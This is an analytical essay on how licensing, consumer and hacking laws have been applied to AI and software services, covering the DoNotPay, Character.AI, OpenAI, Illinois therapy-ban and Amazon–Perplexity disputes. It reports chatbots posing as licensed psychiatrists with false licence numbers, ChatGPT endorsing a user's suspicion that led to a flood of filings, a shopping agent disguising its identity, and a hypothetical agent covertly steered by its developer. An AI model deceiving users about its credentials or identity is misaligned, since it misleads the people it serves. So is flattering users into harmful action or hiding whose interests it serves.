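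Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explained that anyone who appeared would identify themselves as a member and might then be personally liable. In a separate case described in Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, a California court ruled at an early stage that a DAO could count as an ordinary partnership. Anyone who held its voting tokens at the relevant time could then be liable for all the harm it had caused.

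In June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment for the CFTC. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanently banned the DAO from trading and registering (CFTC, 2023). He also ordered the DAO, and any company that hosted its website or registered its domain name, to take the site offline.

The duty to register was an activity rule that applied to whoever ran the platform, so bZeroX could not remove it by giving the platform away. But a penalty is only useful if somebody pays it, and there is no public sign that anyone has. The part of the order about web hosts was the most likely to have an effect, because hosts are ordinary companies with addresses. They could remove the page that most customers used, though not the program on the blockchain. Because nobody argued the other side, the judge never had to weigh the best defence, that people who vote on a piece of software are not necessarily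 running a business.

### The robot lawyer's advertisements

DoNotPay began in 2015 as a chatbot that helped people fight traffic tickets. It later offered to draft contracts, demand letters and court complaints, and called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". According to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, DoNotPay also claimed it could replace the legal industry.

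In September 2024, the FTC, the federal agency that polices deceptive business practices, announced a complaint alleging that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check it. The company settled. Under the final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0 in January 2025, it had to pay $193,000 and write to everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

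The FTC charged DoNotPay with deception rather than with practising law without a licence. American states, not the FTC, license lawyers. The choice of charge greatly affects what a company may do next. In a licensing case, a court decides whether the work was legal work and whether a lawyer did it, and doing the work well is no defence. In a deception case, the FTC has to show that the company's claims were false or unsupported. DoNotPay could therefore go on drafting demand letters after the order and, if it gathered good evidence, could again claim to be as good as a lawyer.

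A company that wrote equally bad letters but promised nothing would not have faced this charge. That is a serious gap if the aim is competent legal help, but it also has some advantage, because a licensing rule would keep good software off the market along with bad.

### Chatbots accused of practising law and medicine

Companies don't usually advertise general-purpose assistants as lawyers, so a complaint about the assistants' legal work needs a basis other than advertising. *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026), which the insurer Nippon Life filed in a federal court in Chicago, accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with a contract and abusing the legal process.

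The case concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim against Nippon. Her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. According to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and ChatGPT answered that she was. She dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself. According to the complaint, as reported in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she then used ChatGPT to help her file 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. When the court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT to start a new lawsuit against Nippon.

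OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). No ruling on that request had become public by early December.

Software probably can't practise law, in the sense that only a person or company can break a licensing rule. If so, either OpenAI practised law through ChatGPT, or Dela Torre represented herself with the help of a tool, as Americans are generally free to do. Licensing laws exist largely to protect clients from bad lawyers, so it is also odd that the plaintiff is Dela Torre's opponent rather than Dela Torre, who took the advice. The opponent is suing because it had to pay for the consequences.

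Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a site where users create characters and talk to them. According to Dechert's summary, the state alleges that "Emilie", a character created by one user, offered to carry out psychiatric assessments, claimed to have practised psychiatry for seven years and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when an investigator asked. Users had interacted with Emilie more than 45,000 times by mid-April 2026.

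Pennsylvania sued on 1 May under its Medical Practice Act "to restrain the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery", according to its Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). The state wants an immediate order to stop the conduct. Brown stresses in *No AI Law, No Problem* that the complaint relies on no new AI statute, and thinks that licensing and consumer laws probably apply to AI tools as they do to people. As in Nippon's case, no ruling was public by early December.

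Pennsylvania chose to blame the company that runs the site rather than the user who wrote Emilie's description. That is sensible in practice, since the company can change every character at once. But much of the case is about a false claim to hold a licence, which makes it more like the DoNotPay case than the statute's name suggests. The state would have more trouble with a chatbot that gave the same psychiatric assessment but said plainly that it was not a doctor.

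Some people who say a chatbot harmed them have sued over the quality of its advice instead. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He would still have a complaint if a licensed doctor had given the same advice.

### The Illinois ban on AI therapy

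The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect when the governor signed it on 1 August 2025. The act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". No person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

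Illinois's therapy rule is triggered by the activity, since it applies to anyone who offers the service, but only a human being can hold the licence. An AI company therefore can't make its therapy chatbot lawful there by meeting any standard. By contrast, an investment company can apply to the FCA for permission, and an AI company can negotiate a prescribing pilot in Utah.

Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and similar support. To use it for notes on a recorded or transcribed session, they must first get the client's written consent. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions on its own, or detect emotions or mental states. It can draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

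The Act exempts religious counselling, support from people who have been through similar problems, and public self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. The self-help exemption could matter a great deal for general-purpose assistants. Suppose someone tells an assistant that she is panicking, and it talks her through a breathing exercise. The exercise is meant to improve her mental health, so on a literal reading the assistant has provided therapy. Its maker could reply that this was self-help and was never claimed to be therapy. If that argument works, the Act could be stricter with a therapist, who is not allowed to use software to detect a client's distress, than with an app that responds to users' distress but does not claim to offer therapy.

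The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The Act has no rule for counting violations. If a company's chatbot gave therapy to 1,000 people, the maximum penalty would be $10,000 if the whole service is one violation and $10 million if each user is a separate one.

IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) presented the law as protection for patients. The department does not appear to have announced any penalty in the sixteen months since. It is willing to pursue unlicensed businesses in other fields, and in 2026 it ordered unlicensed student-debt companies to repay consumers (IDFPR, 2026). Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, a brief item from a news aggregator, reports that the department investigates complaints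 from the public and that one provider, Ash Therapy, has blocked users in Illinois. If so, the law has had some effect without a fine, though Ash Therapy may have been the company most anxious to comply.

Six other states have banned AI therapy chatbots without waiting for results: Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. That brought the total to seven by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

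### Whether the user or the company entered Amazon's shop

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon did not want the assistant in its store. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), sent on 31 October, accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and told it to make its agents identify themselves. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), and Amazon sued in November.

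Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had to show that Perplexity deliberately accessed a computer without permission, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The customers had given Perplexity's assistant permission to use their accounts, but the judge thought Amazon's refusal was decisive.

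The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August. It focused on who had accessed Amazon's computers, and held that the user had, with Perplexity's help, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. When a user asks the assistant to buy something, it takes screenshots of the browser window on her computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers determine the next step and send back instructions, such as which button to click, and her computer carries them out.

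The judges also said that the assistant could not have accessed anything itself, because the CFAA applies to persons and the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They worried that, because the CFAA is a criminal law, Amazon's reading might make it a crime for ordinary shoppers to send an agent to buy soap.

The court ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under the two hacking laws, and left open claims based on contract or on harm that the assistant causes. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that the outcome could differ if an agent acted with more autonomy, or if an AI company's servers contacted the website directly.

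Under this reasoning, legal responsibility depends on an engineering choice. If two agents bought the same soap from the same shop on the same instruction, one through the user's browser and the other from an AI company's data centre, only the company behind the second agent might have "accessed" the shop. If courts reasoned the same way about lending, which the Ninth Circuit did not suggest, the maker of a savings agent could route loan applications through a customer's laptop and say that the customer had arranged her own loan. Legislators can prevent this by writing an activity rule that covers anyone who arranges the activity, whichever computer sends the form.

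The user may also have less control than the ruling implies. Christina Lee, a legal scholar whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent that supposedly works for someone else. For example, a developer could set up a shopping agent to prefer shops that share revenue with the developer, and the user would never see the instruction. It seems wrong to treat a purchase made this way as entirely the user's act.

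#### From hacking law to contract

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit again refused Amazon's request to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. The accusation is unproven, but it could matter a good deal because the August ruling depends heavily on how the software works. No decision on the amended complaint was public by early December.

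A contract claim could shift the burden to customers, because they agreed to Amazon's conditions. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks what legal position Perplexity's users are in if Perplexity is not liable. He sees no easy answer. Shops need to be able to keep out hostile software, but they will also claim more control than they need, and few people check a website's terms before each visit.

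On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, without waiting for a court to rule. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, though Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Blocking Muse took a weekend, whereas ten months of litigation against Perplexity had failed to get Amazon the same result. A large shop can effectively keep agents out, but it isn't neutral about them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised pages it uses to sell things.

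### Which laws did the work

| Case | Legal basis | Who had to answer | Position in early December 2026 | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ooki DAO | Registration of trading businesses | The DAO | Default judgment; no known payment | Activity |
| DoNotPay | Ban on deceptive claims | The company | Settled for $193,000 | General consumer law |
| Illinois therapy Act | Ban on unlicensed therapy | Anyone offering therapy | No known penalty | Activity |
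| Pennsylvania v. Character.AI | Medical licensing | The company running the site | No known ruling | Activity |
| Nippon v. OpenAI | Legal licensing and two general claims | The developer | No known ruling | Activity and general law |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Hacking law, then contract | The agent's maker | Court order lifted; case continues | General law |

Public authorities brought three of the five lawsuits in the table, one of them under general consumer law. California also recently sued OpenAI over public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety, so two of the four lawsuits by public authorities were based on general law. The two private companies also used general law, Amazon for its whole case and Nippon for two of its three claims. General law is therefore about as common as activity rules in this small group, and no plaintiff relied on a rule triggered by a company's size,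 spending or AI model.

These cases give some support to activity rules. The CFTC and Pennsylvania both used laws that don't mention language models. Consumer law applied to DoNotPay, as an activity rule would have, even though the company was far too small for any of the frontier laws to cover.

But these cases do not show that existing licensing rules already deal with the problem. In none of them did a court decide, after hearing both sides, that a company had practiced a licensed profession through its software. The CFTC won because nobody defended the DAO, and DoNotPay settled a different charge. When authorities rely on consumer law, they mostly protect people from false promises rather than from bad work.

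People who favour company rules can point out that an identifiable company was involved wherever an order seems likely to have worked. DoNotPay had a bank account and a list of subscribers, and the companies hosting Ooki's website could take it down. This is a good reason to make some company answerable, but it gives little reason to choose that company by its research budget. The new frontier laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, so their absence from this list is no evidence that they fail to do so.

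### The cases nobody brought

Each of these cases involved somebody to sue, or at least a website with a chat box. An agency can't bring a case against an agent whose operator it can't find, so the list includes no cases of that kind. The list is therefore not evidence that authorities can usually find the person responsible.

Agencies also choose among the defendants they can find. A month after Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, a reporter at Spotlight PA asked ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots for medical help. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reported that bots on Replika, Talkie and three other sites not run by Character Technologies gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The state's lawsuit named none of the companies behind these five sites. Pennsylvania may have had good reasons to start with one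 company, but a single case provides little evidence of how well the licensing law controls chatbots in general.

Agencies also choose which legal claim to bring, and those with few lawyers will tend to choose the one that is easier to prove. It is much easier to prove that a licence number is false than that a long conversation amounted to psychiatry. The frequency of deception claims therefore partly reflects convenience, and doesn't show that an activity rule would have failed.

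The missing cases might look like one that Fodouop and Ndiaye discuss, involving Tornado Cash, a service that made crypto payments harder to trace. The US Treasury had sanctioned it, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the program that nobody could change, because its power covered only property and those parts were not anybody's property. AI agents that nobody controls are still rare, since most agents depend on a company's model, but they will become more common if people run capable open models on their own machines.

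A state's record of court victories could be misleading. Suppose 200 chatbots give unlicensed medical advice, and the state can identify the companies behind 120 of them. It sues over six and wins five of the cases. Its success rate is 83%, but it has stopped only 2.5% of the chatbots, and neither figure would change if the 80 anonymous ones were gaining users quickly.

### What enforcement records could settle

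Records of dropped complaints would be the most useful. Agencies usually publish their lawsuits and settlements but seldom explain why they dropped a complaint. If each licensing board and consumer agency recorded its reason in a standard form, a few hundred closed complaints would show where the rules fail.

| Why the agency closed the complaint | What it would suggest if it were common |
|---|---|
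| It couldn't find who ran the service | Put duties on developers, web hosts or payment firms |
| It couldn't decide whether the work was regulated | Redraw the definition of the activity |
| The service was poor, but its advertising was honest | Add an activity rule with a standard of quality |
| The fault was in a model that many services shared | Put a duty on the developer |
| The company fixed the problem after a letter | Keep the present rules |

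People who never realise they got bad advice won't complain, so agencies could also test services at random, as Spotlight PA's reporter did on a small scale. Researchers could measure the effect of the therapy bans in seven states by comparing them with states that have no ban. For example, a researcher could try the same 200 services every three months from an address in Illinois and from one in a neighbouring state without a ban. If 60 offered therapy in the neighbouring state and only 20 did in Illinois, the ban would be having an effect even without fines. The researcher could then check whether those 20 were mostly small or anonymous.

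Agencies should also report what happened after each order they won, such as how much money they collected and whether the service, or a copy of it, was still available six months later. In the present statistics, an unpaid penalty against a service that reopens under another name would count as a victory. If that happened often with anonymous operators and seldom with companies that have staff and bank accounts, a better definition of the activity would not help much, and legislators would achieve more by focusing on the banks, hosts and developers that those operators still need.
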